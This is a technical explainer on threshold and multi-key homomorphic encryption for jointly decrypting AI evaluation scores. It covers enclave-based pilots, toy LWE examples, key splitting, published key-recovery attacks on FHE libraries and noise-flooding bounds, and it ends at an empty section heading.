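# Threshold and multi-key homomorphic encryption for joint control over released AI evaluation results

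## What does splitting the decryption key between a model owner and an evaluator achieve?

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data that it cannot read. The result is also encrypted, and only someone with the secret key can decrypt it. Ajorian and Biçer (2026), in *Free-XOR TFHE via Lazy Bootstrapping*, trace the idea to a 1978 paper by Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos. They credit Craig Gentry with the first scheme that could run computations of any depth, which came nearly three decades later. Such schemes are called fully homomorphic encryption, or FHE.

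Threshold FHE is for parties who would not trust one another with the secret key. Anyone can encrypt with the single public key, but the secret key exists only as shares held by different parties, who must cooperate to decrypt anything. Multi-key FHE serves the same purpose, but each party has its own key pair, and decrypting a result computed from several parties' data requires all their secret keys. Both methods suit external testing of AI models, where two organisations need to compute one number from data that neither will show the other.

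### Two secrets and one test

The owner of a commercial model guards its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone who has them can run the model, copy it or remove its safeguards. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) put the cost of training the most advanced models of the time at tens of millions of dollars and note that weight security has also become a national security concern.

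The evaluator keeps its test questions secret because, once they get into training data, a high score may only mean that the model has seen the answers. Some questions, such as those on biology or cyberattacks, are also hazardous in themselves.

Usually the evaluator gives up the secrecy of its questions by sending them through the owner's programming interface, where the owner's servers receive them all in plain text. Some owners offer not to keep the data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this. Because of this risk, the makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of problems and held back the fully private set. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey which estimated that researchers had exposed 4.7 million test items from 263 benchmarks to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by running evaluations.

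Bucknall and colleagues assign each party a set of things it keeps private and a set of things it requires from the other. A privacy problem arises when one party requires something in the other's private set. If this happens in both directions, they call it a mutual privacy problem.

With ordinary FHE, somebody still has to hold the secret key, which decrypts the inputs as well as the result. An owner who holds it can read the encrypted questions, while an evaluator who holds it can decrypt any encrypted weights they can access. In *Threshold-FHE from CKKS*, a talk at a workshop of the US standards agency NIST, Stehlé (2026) calls the key holder in ordinary FHE "a single point of failure".

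### What organisations have tried so far

There is demand for mutual secrecy, but attempts to meet it have used secure enclaves rather than homomorphic encryption. An enclave is a hardware mode that encrypts memory and produces a signed statement of which software is running, so each side can check the software before sending anything in. In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, tested an enclave on an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor with staff from the UK AI Safety Institute and the AI company Anthropic. The trial used public material in place of both sides' secrets. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that GPT-2, a small model that had long been public, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of the public biology dataset CAMEL-bio stood in for the institute's confidential questions.

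The session took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everybody on one call, but moving the data and running the test took only 71 seconds. People spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. Trask and colleagues also did not hide the model's architecture, and Anthropic had access to the institute's evaluation code, according to Beers and Toner (2025) in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*. The trial is therefore decent evidence that a leading laboratory and a government institute would give staff time to the problem, but weak evidence that either would trust the solution with a real secret. OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that it missed the central milestone for this reason.

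Two years later, some organisations did put real secrets at risk. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that outside evaluators had tested a proprietary Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on confidential questions, again inside an enclave. The nonprofit AVERI used prompts from a reserve that the benchmark organisation MLCommons had never run through any model, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private set.

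The technical report on these pilots (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026, *Double Blind Evals*) describes what the participants had to take on trust. An enclave's contents stay secret as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker do not collude. Here the cloud provider was Google, which also owned the model, and Google's services signed and verified the statement about the software. Some of the code that ran the model was also proprietary, so outsiders could not inspect all of it. AVERI knew about these limitations and accepted them.

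An evaluator who would not accept an enclave needs a method whose secrecy rests on mathematics, such as FHE or the older kind of secure multiparty computation, in which the two parties' machines exchange scrambled messages throughout the calculation. Rajore and colleagues measured a system of the older kind on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. It took 12.3 seconds per test item, against 0.05 in an enclave, and generated about 199,000 gigabytes of traffic for 5,153 items, or nearly 39 gigabytes per item. FHE removes most of this traffic because the parties exchange only encrypted inputs and outputs, but it requires heavy computation instead. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, list homomorphic encryption among the options for remote testing but add that it is far from ready for modern language models.

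### What is inside a ciphertext

The security of the main FHE schemes depends on the difficulty of solving linear equations that contain small random errors. Suppose s is a secret list of k numbers, and many random lists a are published, each with its inner product a·s (multiply entry by entry, then add up). With k of these, anybody can solve for s using school algebra. This no longer works if a small random error is added to every product before it is published. *The Beginner's Textbook for Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) gives the intuition: if each error could take r values, an attacker trying to recover the exact equations has r^k combinations to try. Recovering s from the noisy equations is called the learning with errors (LWE) problem, and nobody knows an efficient way to solve it at the sizes that real schemes use.

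Encryption hides a message inside one such noisy equation. Ajorian and Biçer write the ciphertext as a pair (a, b), where a is random and

b = a·s + Δm + e (mod q).

Here m is the message, e is a small error called the ciphertext noise, and q is the ciphertext modulus. All arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by q. The factor Δ spaces out the possible messages so that the noise fits between them. To decrypt, the key holder computes the inner product a·s and subtracts it from b, which leaves Δm + e. Dividing by Δ and rounding then gives m, as long as e is smaller than Δ/2 in absolute value.

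In a toy version, let q = 1024 and Δ = 64, so that a message can be any whole number from 0 to 15, and let the secret be a single number, s = 37. Suppose a model has answered 11 questions correctly, so m = 11, and suppose the values drawn for encryption are a = 211 and e = 3. Then a·s = 7,807, which is 639 modulo 1024, and b = 639 + 64·11 + 3 = 1,346, which is 322 modulo 1024. The ciphertext is (211, 322).

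Adding ciphertexts adds their messages. A second batch of questions with 2 correct answers might give the ciphertext (90, 390), with noise 4. The sum of the two pairs is (301, 712), and decryption with s = 37 gives 839, which is 13·64 + 7. The message is the correct total, 13, and the noise is 7, the sum of 3 and 4. Multiplying a ciphertext by a known number multiplies both the message and the noise by that number. Three times (90, 390) is (270, 146), which decrypts to 396, or 6·64 + 12, so the message has gone from 2 to 6 and the noise from 4 to 12.

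Noise growth is the main nuisance in homomorphic encryption. Ajorian and Biçer give the chance of a wrong decryption as erfc(l/√2) with l = Δ/(2σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and erfc is the complementary error function, which measures the tails of the bell curve. With the toy example's Δ and σ = 4, that chance is about one in 10^15. Adding a hundred such ciphertexts raises σ to 40, and decryption then fails 42% of the time. Real schemes start with a far larger q, which leaves more room for noise. When that room runs out, they use bootstrapping, a slow process invented by Gentry in which the computer runs the decryption procedure itself under encryption to produce a fresh ciphertext of the same message with less noise.

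Multiplying two ciphertexts together takes extra material, and this is why an FHE scheme has more than the usual two keys. The secret key decrypts. The public key lets anyone encrypt, and is in essence a batch of encryptions of zero that the sender adds up at random before putting the message on top. The evaluation key goes to whoever computes. In the scheme that Asharov, Jain and colleagues (2012), in *Multiparty Computation with Low Communication, Computation and Interaction via Threshold FHE*, build on, the product of two ciphertexts is an expression of degree two in the secret key, and the evaluation key contains encrypted products of the key's entries that bring the expression back to the usual form. Both the public key and the evaluation key can be out in the open. (Cryptographers call the computing machine "the evaluator", which is unfortunate when an evaluator is also the organisation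 that sets the test. "Server" is a safer word for the machine.)

Four schemes account for most of the literature on joint decryption.

- BFV does exact arithmetic on whole numbers modulo some p and keeps the message in the high digits, as in the toy.
- BGV does the same kind of arithmetic but keeps the message in the low digits and the noise above it.
- CKKS works with approximate real or complex numbers, which suits machine learning, and lets the noise count as part of the rounding error.
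- TFHE, with its relative FHEW, handles single bits or small integers and can look up a value in a table during each bootstrapping.

Practical versions replace the lists of numbers with polynomials, so one ciphertext holds many values (65,536 real numbers in Stehlé's CKKS setup). The equation for b keeps the same form.

### Cutting the key in two

Decryption uses the secret s only to compute the product a·s. If s = s1 + s2, then a·s = a·s1 + a·s2, so one party can compute the first term and the other party the second, and neither has to show its share.

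In the toy example, the owner holds s1 = 500 and the evaluator holds s2 = 561. These add up to 1,061, which is 37 modulo 1024. Nobody needs to write down 37, the full key. Given the result ciphertext (211, 322), the owner computes 211·500 modulo 1024 and gets a partial decryption of 28. The evaluator computes 211·561 modulo 1024 and gets 611. The two partial decryptions add up to 639, and 322 minus 639 is 707 modulo 1024. Since 707 = 11·64 + 3, it rounds to a score of 11.

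With its own share alone, the owner can subtract 28 from 322, which leaves the pair (211, 294). This is a valid ciphertext of the score, now encrypted under the evaluator's share instead of the joint key. If the owner tries to read it anyway, 294 divided by 64 rounds to 5, which is unrelated to the score. Likewise, if the evaluator applies only its own share, it gets an ordinary encryption under the owner's share.

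The toy example is insecure. With one secret number below 1024, an attacker can try every value. A partial decryption also reveals its share. Since 859 is the inverse of 211 modulo 1024, multiplying the partial decryption, 28, by 859 modulo 1024 gives the share, 500. Real keys have hundreds or thousands of entries, and real protocols add fresh noise to each partial decryption before it is sent. Without that noise, an attacker could still recover the share by the same method with more algebra.

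The construction for lattice schemes goes back to Asharov and colleagues, who credit an earlier threshold version of plain LWE encryption for the main ideas in their decryption step. If two parties use the same public random matrix, the sum of their public keys is a valid public key for the sum of their secret keys, so each party can generate its own key pair and publish only the public key. The evaluation key is harder to generate because it involves products of one party's secret with the other's, which requires an extra round of messages.

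Mouchet (2024) notes in *Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption* that every operation that uses the secret key, including decryption, is an affine function of that key (a multiple of it plus a constant). The parties can therefore each apply the operation to a share of the key and add up the results.

This is n-out-of-n decryption, in which every share holder must take part. With only an owner and an evaluator, each can veto decryption, but if either loses its share or permanently stops responding, the score can never be read. A t-out-of-n scheme, in which any t of the n holders can decrypt, becomes useful once a regulator or an arbiter joins as a third holder.

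### Where the weights sit

How much the split adds depends on what is encrypted under the joint key. The two ways to arrange an evaluation differ in what the owner encrypts.

In layout A the owner encrypts its weights and the evaluator encrypts its questions, both under the joint public key. No secrets are readable during the computation, so any server can run it, including a rented one that neither side trusts. Stehlé's talk describes a working example in iris recognition. One party holds encrypted iris scans as queries, the database of known scans is also encrypted, and the server computes whether a query matches any entry. The demonstration compared 992 query vectors with 115,000 entries, and the share holders decrypt only a yes or a no. Testing an encrypted model with encrypted questions has the same structure, although comparing irises takes much less computation than running a language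 model.

Layout A depends completely on splitting the key. Both the weights and the questions are encrypted under the same key, so if either the owner or the evaluator held all of it, that party could read the other's secret. The owner also has to disclose the model's architecture, because it determines which operations the server carries out, and many owners would balk at that. Rajore and colleagues note the same requirement for multiparty computation.

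In layout B, the owner keeps its weights unencrypted on its own machines and runs the model on encrypted questions. Multiplying a ciphertext by a known number takes relatively little computation, so this layout needs less computation than the other, and the architecture can stay private. Asharov and colleagues point out that one powerful party can do the whole computation, and then it never has to send its own encrypted input to anyone. They had in mind a party with a huge input working with others whose inputs are small, which describes a model owner and an evaluator fairly well.

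Splitting the key matters less here, because ordinary FHE nearly suffices. In the standard two-party setup, the evaluator encrypts its questions under its own key, the owner runs the model on them, and the evaluator decrypts the result. This already keeps both secrets fairly safe, since the owner never sees the questions unencrypted and the weights stay with the owner. But only the evaluator learns the score, and the owner has to trust whatever number it announces. With a joint key, the two parties have to decrypt the same result ciphertext together, so the evaluator cannot read the result in private and withhold it, and both get the same score if they follow the protocol. That could be reason enough to split the key for an owner worried about what an outside evaluator will publish.

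### One evaluation from start to finish

Asharov and colleagues describe a three-round protocol, which needs a fourth round if a separate server does the computing. For a model test, it works roughly as follows.

1. The parties agree on the scheme, its parameters and the function to compute, including how to grade the answers. They also fix a string of public random numbers, which their keys will share.
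2. Each party draws its key share and publishes the matching public piece. Both add the pieces up to get the joint public key.
3. In a second exchange they assemble the evaluation key. By now the joint public key exists, so the evaluator can encrypt its questions and the correct answers in the same round. In layout A the owner encrypts the weights.
4. The server runs the model on the encrypted questions and grades the encrypted outputs. In layout B the server is the owner's.
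5. The server sends the result ciphertext to both parties.
6. Each party computes its partial decryption, adds noise, and sends it to the other. Both add up, subtract and round, and both have the score.

Mouchet treats key generation as a one-time setup whose overhead the parties can spread over many computations. A second test of the same model would therefore reuse the keys and start at step 3 with new questions.

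Step 4 requires a test that a server can grade under encryption. For question i, Rajore and colleagues define a value z_i that is 1 if the model's output matches the correct answer and 0 if it does not. The accuracy is the sum of the z_i divided by the number of questions t. Because this grading is mechanical, a server can compute the accuracy under encryption and return only that number. In the 2026 enclave pilot, AVERI's staff graded the model's answers themselves, so they had to read them. A test like that can produce a single encrypted score only if another model does the grading, also under encryption. Otherwise, the model owner and evaluator must jointly decrypt the answers, which reveals much more than a score.

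### When one of the parties cheats

So far both parties have followed the protocol. A protocol is passively secure if it protects against parties who follow its instructions but try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. Aloufi, Hu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Computing Blindfolded on Data Homomorphically Encrypted under Multiple Keys* that this snooping is hard to detect because nothing abnormal happens, so a protocol has to prevent it. Active security also covers parties who deviate, for example by sending false values, replaying old messages or altering ciphertexts. Mouchet's protocol assumes a passive adversary, who may control all the parties but one. With two parties, each is therefore protected against the other's snooping.

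An owner with a commercial interest in the score may alter it as well as snoop, and the toy example shows how easily. Suppose the owner wants to add two points. Its honest partial decryption is 28, but it subtracts 2·64 = 128 and sends the result, −100, which is 924 modulo 1024. The evaluator adds 611, subtracts the sum from 322 and gets 835 modulo 1024, or 13·64 + 3. The score is now 13, and the noise is still 3, so it doesn't reveal the change. The owner did not need to know the true score to raise it, and the evaluator has no other number to check the result against.

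Asharov and colleagues address this by requiring every party to give a zero-knowledge proof in each round that it is following the protocol. Such a proof convinces the other side that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here the owner would have to prove that its message is the product of a and the key share behind its published key piece, plus noise of permitted size, which it could not do for 924. They first prove their basic protocol secure against an attacker who follows the steps but picks the supposedly random numbers to suit itself. Adding the zero-knowledge proofs extends this security to attackers who deviate from the steps, with no additional rounds.

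The server can cheat too, but this is easier to detect in layout A. The homomorphic computation is deterministic and uses no secret inputs, so a suspicious party can repeat it, or a sample of it, and check that the ciphertext matches. In layout B, only the owner has the weights, so nobody else can repeat the calculation. Asharov and colleagues propose that a distrusted server supply a short proof that its result is correct. For a language model, the proof would have to cover the entire run, which would add to the computation already needed to run the model under encryption.

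Even with every proof in place, one party has to send its partial decryption last. Once it has received the other's, it can read the score and withhold its own if it dislikes the result. Asharov and colleagues call their guarantee security with abort. They can offer fairness, where either everyone gets the result or nobody does, only if fewer than half of the parties cheat, which in a two-party setup means that neither does.

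## Why must noise be added before decryption, and how much?

A partial decryption without noise is a linear equation in a secret key share. In the toy example, one such equation revealed the owner's share. A real share has k entries, so an attacker needs k equations, which can be collected from about k partial decryptions and solved with basic algebra. The polynomial versions of the schemes are even easier to attack because one ciphertext packs thousands of equations together, so a single partial decryption without noise reveals the whole share as long as the polynomial a has an inverse.

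Passelègue and Stehlé's *Low Communication Threshold Fully Homomorphic Encryption* also describes how the combined decryption result leaks the key. When the parties combine their partial decryptions, they get Δm + e, which they round to recover the score m. Since both then know m, they also know e. Subtracting Δm and e from b leaves a·s, an exact equation in the joint key. In the toy example, 322 − 11·64 − 3 is −385, or 639 modulo 1024, and dividing that by 211 modulo 1024 gives 37, the joint key that nobody was supposed to hold.

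With ordinary FHE this is harmless if only the key holder sees the result, but in a joint evaluation it breaks security. In layout A, where the weights are encrypted, either party could then decrypt the other's secret.

In the standard remedy, from Asharov and colleagues, the owner sends a·s1 + d1 instead of a·s1, where d1 is fresh random noise, and the evaluator sends a·s2 + d2. Subtracting both from b leaves Δm + e − d1 − d2, which still rounds to m if the noise terms together stay below Δ/2. Cryptographers call this noise flooding or smudging. The evaluator knows d2 and can subtract it, so d1 must be large enough to hide the owner's share by itself. The same applies to d2 and the evaluator's share, so Δ must be large enough for the result to round correctly with both noise terms included.

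### Attackers who follow the rules

The usual security test for encryption, IND-CPA (indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack), lets the attacker see encryptions but not decryptions. That doesn't fit an evaluation where both parties see the score. A newer notion, IND-CPA-D, also lets the attacker see decryptions. It is defined as a game against a challenger who has secretly flipped a coin.

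1. The attacker submits pairs of messages. The challenger encrypts the first of every pair if the coin shows heads and the second if it shows tails, and hands over the ciphertexts.
2. The attacker picks functions, and the challenger computes them on those ciphertexts.
3. The attacker asks for decryptions. It gets one only if both versions of the messages lead to the same result.
4. The attacker guesses the coin.

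A scheme is secure if no efficient attacker guesses correctly noticeably more than half the time. Every ciphertext in the game is honestly generated, and the attacker could compute every permitted result without help. The extra access is therefore harmless if the scheme always decrypts exactly.

Li and Micciancio introduced the notion in 2021 because CKKS is not such a scheme. CKKS decryption returns m + e without rounding, so an attacker who knows m can subtract it to get e, then recover the key with the algebra above. They tested the attack on four libraries (HEAAN, SEAL, HElib and PALISADE), using functions common in machine learning such as means and variances, and recovered keys quickly. The fix was to add noise to a CKKS result before sharing it. Li and Micciancio also gave a proof that exact schemes such as BFV were immune.

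The proof is correct, but it applies only when decryption practically never fails. In 2024 two teams showed that real libraries don't meet that condition. To keep q small, most libraries estimate the noise of a sum as if the ciphertexts were independent and their errors partly cancelled. If an attacker adds a ciphertext to itself, the errors don't cancel. The noise then crosses the rounding threshold while the library's estimate is still well below it, and the wrong results reveal how large the noise was.

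Cheon, Choe and colleagues, in *Attacks Against the IND-CPAD Security of Exact FHE Schemes*, broke the default BFV implementation in the OpenFHE library this way, with as little as one decryption. Their attack on TFHE-rs, a TFHE library, is less practical because it needs failed bootstrappings. At the default settings, these have a probability of about 2^−40, and a single processor thread would take about 300 years to produce one. They therefore ran the attack on weakened settings with a failure rate of about 1%, where it recovered 597 of 600 key entries. For the default settings, they simulated the failures and needed at most 256 of them to recover the whole key. Their fix is to choose parameters that make failures much rarer, though this slows computation somewhat.

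Checri, Sirdey and colleagues, in *On the practical CPAD security of “exact” and threshold FHE schemes*, attacked more libraries, including Lattigo, which supports threshold decryption. Lattigo already added smudging noise, but its default standard deviation was 3.2, about the same as that of the noise in a fresh encryption. This slowed the attack without stopping it. Even a standard deviation of 2^30, used in the library's examples, left a slower variant practical, because that variant looks for ciphertexts whose noise is exactly zero. The smudging noise has to scale with the actual ciphertext noise and the desired security level, and Checri and colleagues want libraries to make smudging compulsory. Only HElib withstood their attack. It keeps an upper bound on the noise in each ciphertext and does not decrypt when that bound gets too high.

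Flooding can also fail if it relies on a bad estimate of the error. OpenFHE protected CKKS with a published formula for the noise, but used an average-case estimate of the error in it. Guo, Nabokov and colleagues, in *Key Recovery Attacks on Approximate Homomorphic Encryption with Non-Worst-Case Noise Flooding Countermeasures*, recovered the key in all 100 trials, each time from one shared decryption. By their formulas, the flooding noise in these trials was several thousand times smaller than the error it was meant to hide. Raising the security setting in the formula only delays the attack, because the work it requires grows in proportion to the added bits. They propose estimating the noise for the worst case instead, which makes the computation considerably slower.

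| Target | Attack by | Decryptions used | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFV in SEAL | Checri and colleagues | 664,138 | 1 min 20 s |
| BFV in OpenFHE, 256-bit setting | Checri and colleagues | 6,630,736 | 75 min 30 s |
| TFHE in TFHElib, 128-bit setting | Checri and colleagues | 146,072 | 0.2 s |
| Threshold BFV in Lattigo, five parties, default smudging | Checri and colleagues | 1,137,984 | 18 min 20 s |
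| CKKS with flooding in OpenFHE | Guo and colleagues | 1 | about 1 min |

A model owner who has to take part in every decryption would notice a million requests, so limiting the number of decryptions would defeat the first four attacks in the table. It would not defeat the last one, or the attack on BFV by Cheon and colleagues, which needs only one decryption.

Splitting the key doesn't prevent IND-CPA-D attacks. Cheon and colleagues prove that any such attack on a scheme also works on its threshold version, with the same running time and probability of success, even if the attacker holds no key share. Many uses of ordinary FHE never reveal a decrypted result to anyone else, so they don't need IND-CPA-D security. But in the threshold setting, Cheon and colleagues write, access to decryptions "is the default option".

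### The smudging bound

Suppose the owner draws d1 uniformly from the whole numbers between −B and B. The evaluator receives a·s1 + d1. Since b = a·s1 + a·s2 + Δm + e, the evaluator can rewrite that message as

a·s1 + d1 = b − a·s2 − Δm + (d1 − e).

Once the evaluator has the score, it knows b, a·s2 and Δm, so it learns only d1 − e from the owner's message. This is the owner's noise shifted by the ciphertext noise. If a shift by e barely changes the distribution of d1, the evaluator could have made a message that looks just like the owner's by drawing its own noise from that distribution and adding it to b − a·s2 − Δm. This gives simulation security, which means the evaluator could have produced everything it sees from the score and its own data.

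The usual measure of such a change is the statistical distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each value. No test can tell the two distributions apart with an advantage larger than this, however much computing power it uses.

Under the smudging bound, shifting uniform integer noise on [−B, B] by a whole number e changes its distribution by a statistical distance of at most |e|/(2B + 1). The noise has 2B + 1 possible values both before and after the shift, each with probability 1/(2B + 1). If |e| is no more than 2B + 1, the two ranges overlap except for |e| values at each end. The probabilities are equal inside the overlap, so only the 2|e| values outside it contribute to the distance. Each contributes 1/(2B + 1), and the statistical distance is half the total, which is |e|/(2B + 1). For a larger shift, the ranges don't overlap and the distance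 is 1, which is below the bound.

With B = 100 and e = 3, for example, the distance is 3/201, or about 1.5%. An attacker who sees one message learns very little about e, but one who sees thousands can average out the noise. Passelègue and Stehlé prove a similar bound for Gaussian (bell-curve) noise: the distance is at most a constant times |e|/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

The bound holds for any e, including one that an attacker has arranged, but B must be much larger than the largest possible e. Guo and colleagues violated this condition by making the real error exceed the estimate.

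### A case with two parties

Suppose the ciphertext noise after a model test can reach 2^20 and each party draws its flooding noise from [−2^60, 2^60]. The distance for one coefficient is then 2^20/(2^61 + 1), or about 2^−41.

This security requires a larger ciphertext modulus q. Without flooding, decryption works if 2^20 is less than Δ/2, so Δ = 2^22 is enough. With flooding, the total noise can reach 2^60 + 2^60 + 2^20, slightly more than 2^61, so the smallest power of two that works is Δ = 2^63. To hold the same messages, q must grow by the same factor of 2^41, which makes it 41 bits longer.

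A polynomial ciphertext reveals many coefficients, and with 8,192 of them the distances add up to at most 2^13 · 2^−41 = 2^−28 for a single release. If the parties use the same key for 1,000 releases, the total is about 2^−18, or one in 270,000, which is poor protection for the weights of a commercial model. Reducing the total to 2^−40 would take 22 more bits of noise, raising B to 2^82 and Δ to 2^85.

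There are two ways to cut this bill. A score needs only one coefficient, and TFHE's bootstrapping already includes a step that extracts a single coefficient into a ciphertext of its own. If the server does the same to the score before anyone decrypts it, the factor of 8,192 disappears. The second way is a better method of adding up. Lee, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Pythagorean Composition for Adaptive Cryptographic Games*, published a computer-checked proof for Gaussian noise that is γ times as wide as the largest error. Their proof doesn't add statistical distances. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, which comes to at most n/(2γ²) per release of n coefficients. These divergences add up over r releases, even if the attacker chooses each request after seeing the previous answer, and a single conversion at the end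 gives a total distance of

√(rn)/(2γ), instead of r√n/(2γ) from converting after every release.

For n = 8,192, r = 1,000 and γ = 2^40, the total is about 2^−29.5, or one in 770 million. Converting each time would give about 2^−24.5. The theorem covers decryption with a single key, and Lee and colleagues name threshold protocols as a possible next application. The same calculation should apply to threshold protocols, because there too the leak is a known result plus an error plus fresh noise.

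Checri and colleagues measured how much smudging enlarges the modulus and slows multiplication in OpenFHE's BFV with five parties. A computation with four multiplications in a row normally needs a 240-bit modulus. With proper smudging it needs 310 bits, and each multiplication takes 1.45 times as long. With three multiplications in a row, the modulus grows from 180 to 258 bits, so the polynomials must double in length to keep the same security, and multiplications take 3.2 times as long. The largest slowdown they measured was a factor of 4.3. The number of parties has little effect because each additional party adds only a little to the total noise.

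The width of the noise depends on a security parameter λ, which cryptographers typically set to 128. The early constructions that Passelègue and Stehlé describe use noise 2^λ times the error. Checri and colleagues set the standard deviation at 2^(λ/2) times that of the ciphertext noise, which for λ = 128 is 2^64 and leaves a distance of very roughly 2^−64. Morona-Mínguez, Pérez-González and Pedrouzo-Ulloa (2026) point out in *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* that noise of this size no longer fits into the 64-bit words that processors handle. For averaging, where the ciphertexts are otherwise small, they find that smudging for λ ≥ 128 can easily double the data sent.

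### Trying to get by with less

The added noise must be much larger than it otherwise would be because the ciphertext noise depends on the data. When a server multiplies encryptions of m1 and m2 with noises e1 and e2, the noise of the product in BFV and CKKS is mostly m1·e2 + m2·e1. Passelègue and Stehlé compare 0·0 + 0·0 with B·B + B·(−B), where B is now a large message. Both equal zero, but the noise is roughly B times larger in the second. Similarly, two test runs with the same score can leave different noise, depending on the individual answers.

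Moderate noise cannot hide a difference like this. Passelègue and Stehlé extend an earlier result about CKKS to show that, if nothing else randomises the ciphertext first, flooding at decryption needs noise of order at least 2^(λ/4), which is 2^32 for λ = 128.

In 2023 Boudgoust and Scholl tried to avoid the exponential factor. They started from circuit-private FHE, in which the server randomises its computation so that the result ciphertext doesn't reveal how it was computed. They also replaced the statistical distance with the Rényi divergence, which bounds the ratio between two probabilities instead of their difference. If an attacker has a tiny chance of success in an ideal world, and the divergence between the ideal and real worlds is small, its chance in the real world is also tiny. With this argument, the noise only has to grow with the number of decryptions, which means about 10 extra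 bits for 1,000 releases.

The argument works for attacks that search for something, such as an entire message, but not for the coin-guessing games that define the security of encryption. An attacker in those games already has a one-half probability of success by luck, so a bound that allows even a doubling of that probability is worthless. Boudgoust and Scholl therefore first proved that an attacker cannot recover a whole random message. They then used such messages to mask the real data, in a conversion that was supposed to give security in the coin-guessing sense too.

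Passelègue and Stehlé showed that the conversion fails by building a scheme that satisfies all its conditions but is insecure after conversion. In that scheme, the noise of a result depends on the plaintext and the secret key together. An attacker who chooses a plaintext after seeing the challenge ciphertext can learn enough about the key to tell which message the challenge contains. After Passelègue and Stehlé reported a flaw in the proof, Boudgoust and Scholl reduced their claim to selective security, in which the attacker must announce all its requests before seeing any challenge.

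Passelègue and Stehlé's attack refutes the general theorem but does not break any product, since nobody would deploy the scheme they built. Selective security might also be enough for a single evaluation, because the parties fix the function in advance. But if they reuse their keys for a second test, they will choose its questions after seeing the first result, and selective security does not cover that case.

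Passelègue and Stehlé's own repair moves the large noise to the server. They call it double-flood-and-round.

1. The server computes the result ciphertext with a very large modulus and adds flooding noise about 2^λ times the error.
2. It divides everything by a number of similar size and rounds at random. This leaves a small ciphertext, whose noise now follows a known bell curve that doesn't depend on the computation.
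3. The parties compute partial decryptions of the small ciphertext and add only a little noise of their own. The amount doesn't depend on how many decryptions they make.

The proof for the third step follows an analysis in Micciancio and Suhl's *Simulation-Secure Threshold PKE from LWE with Polynomial Modulus*. They developed it for ordinary public-key encryption, where nobody computes on the ciphertexts.

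The parties must not know the server's random choices. This rules out layout B, because the server there belongs to the owner. In layout A the parties could rent a server, but they would have to trust it not to collude with either of them. According to *Threshold FHE with Short Decryption Shares without a Semi-trusted Server* (Okada and Takagi, 2026), one party that colludes with the server can efficiently recover the secret key. The paper's two schemes do not need the server's help. Each party rounds its own partial decryption before sending it, so the messages are still short. One scheme works with any number of parties, but its shares grow steeply with that number. The other avoids this growth by using Shamir secret sharing, which splits a secret using polynomials.

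Shortening the messages helps little when an owner and an evaluator exchange one score, because a full-size partial decryption is only about 0.6 megabytes at a modulus of 310 bits and 16,384 coefficients. The larger modulus is a bigger problem during the computation. Noah's Ark, a threshold version of TFHE that Dahl and colleagues proposed in 2023, addresses this by computing with ordinary small parameters. Only at the end does the server bootstrap the result ciphertext into a larger format, with a modulus of 2^128 instead of 2^64, which has room for flooding. The larger modulus is therefore needed once per result instead of at every step. Cheon and colleagues describe an attack on Noah's Ark that relies on failures in this last bootstrapping, but they estimate that the failure probability for the weakest of the four parameter sets is at least 2^−73. Such failures would be too rare to observe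 unless the true probability is far above that minimum. Another option is to remove the revealing noise before decryption instead of masking it, which requires a different protocol.

### CKKS and the pass/fail bit

In BFV, rounding removes the flooding noise, but CKKS doesn't round, so the noise stays in the result. If the noise is 2^40 times the error, the parties lose about 40 bits of precision. Bergamaschi, Costache and colleagues say in *Revisiting the Security of Approximate FHE with Noise-Flooding Countermeasures* that provably secure flooding limits CKKS to 8 or 16 bits of precision at parameter sizes people consider reasonable. Checri and colleagues conclude that CKKS loses much of its appeal in the threshold setting.

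That verdict is too harsh for simple computations. *A Critical Look into Threshold Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (Morona-Mínguez, Pedrouzo-Ulloa and Pérez-González, 2024) compared threshold CKKS and BFV for averaging, both with large smudging noise, and found that they perform about equally well, since BFV also needs extra room for the noise. The difficulty in CKKS is keeping a long computation precise enough that the result is still useful after the noise is added. *Leveraging Discrete CKKS to Bootstrap in High Precision* (Choe, Kim and colleagues, 2025) puts the required precision at about 80 bits or more, while many applications would otherwise need only about 20. Its bootstrapping method reaches 80 bits with polynomials of 65,536 coefficients and has 64% higher throughput than the best earlier method.

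Eight bits are enough to report a percentage. A pass or a fail needs only one bit, and the server can clean that bit before the parties flood it. Suppose it has compared the encrypted score with a pass mark, and the outcome is a number x close to 0 or 1. It then computes

f(x) = 3x² − 2x³.

For a small error ε, f(ε) = 3ε² − 2ε³ and f(1 − ε) = 1 − 3ε² + 2ε³, so each round reduces the error to about 3ε², whether the value is near 0 or 1. An initial error of 0.1 shrinks to 0.028, then 0.0023, then 0.000016, and after five rounds it is about 2^−59. Flooding noise 2^40 times as large would still be only about 2^−19, which is too small to make a reader confuse 0 with 1.

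Each cleaning round takes two sequential multiplications, so five rounds use ten levels of the computation. Cleaning also cannot remove the noise that its own multiplications add, and the server has to run the last rounds at around 60 bits of precision for the example to work. The function maps x = 1/2 to itself, so an undecided comparison stays undecided. Since a score is a whole number of correct answers, the parties can avoid this by setting the pass mark halfway between two whole numbers and making the comparison sharp enough to separate them.

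### Is IND-CPA-D too strict?

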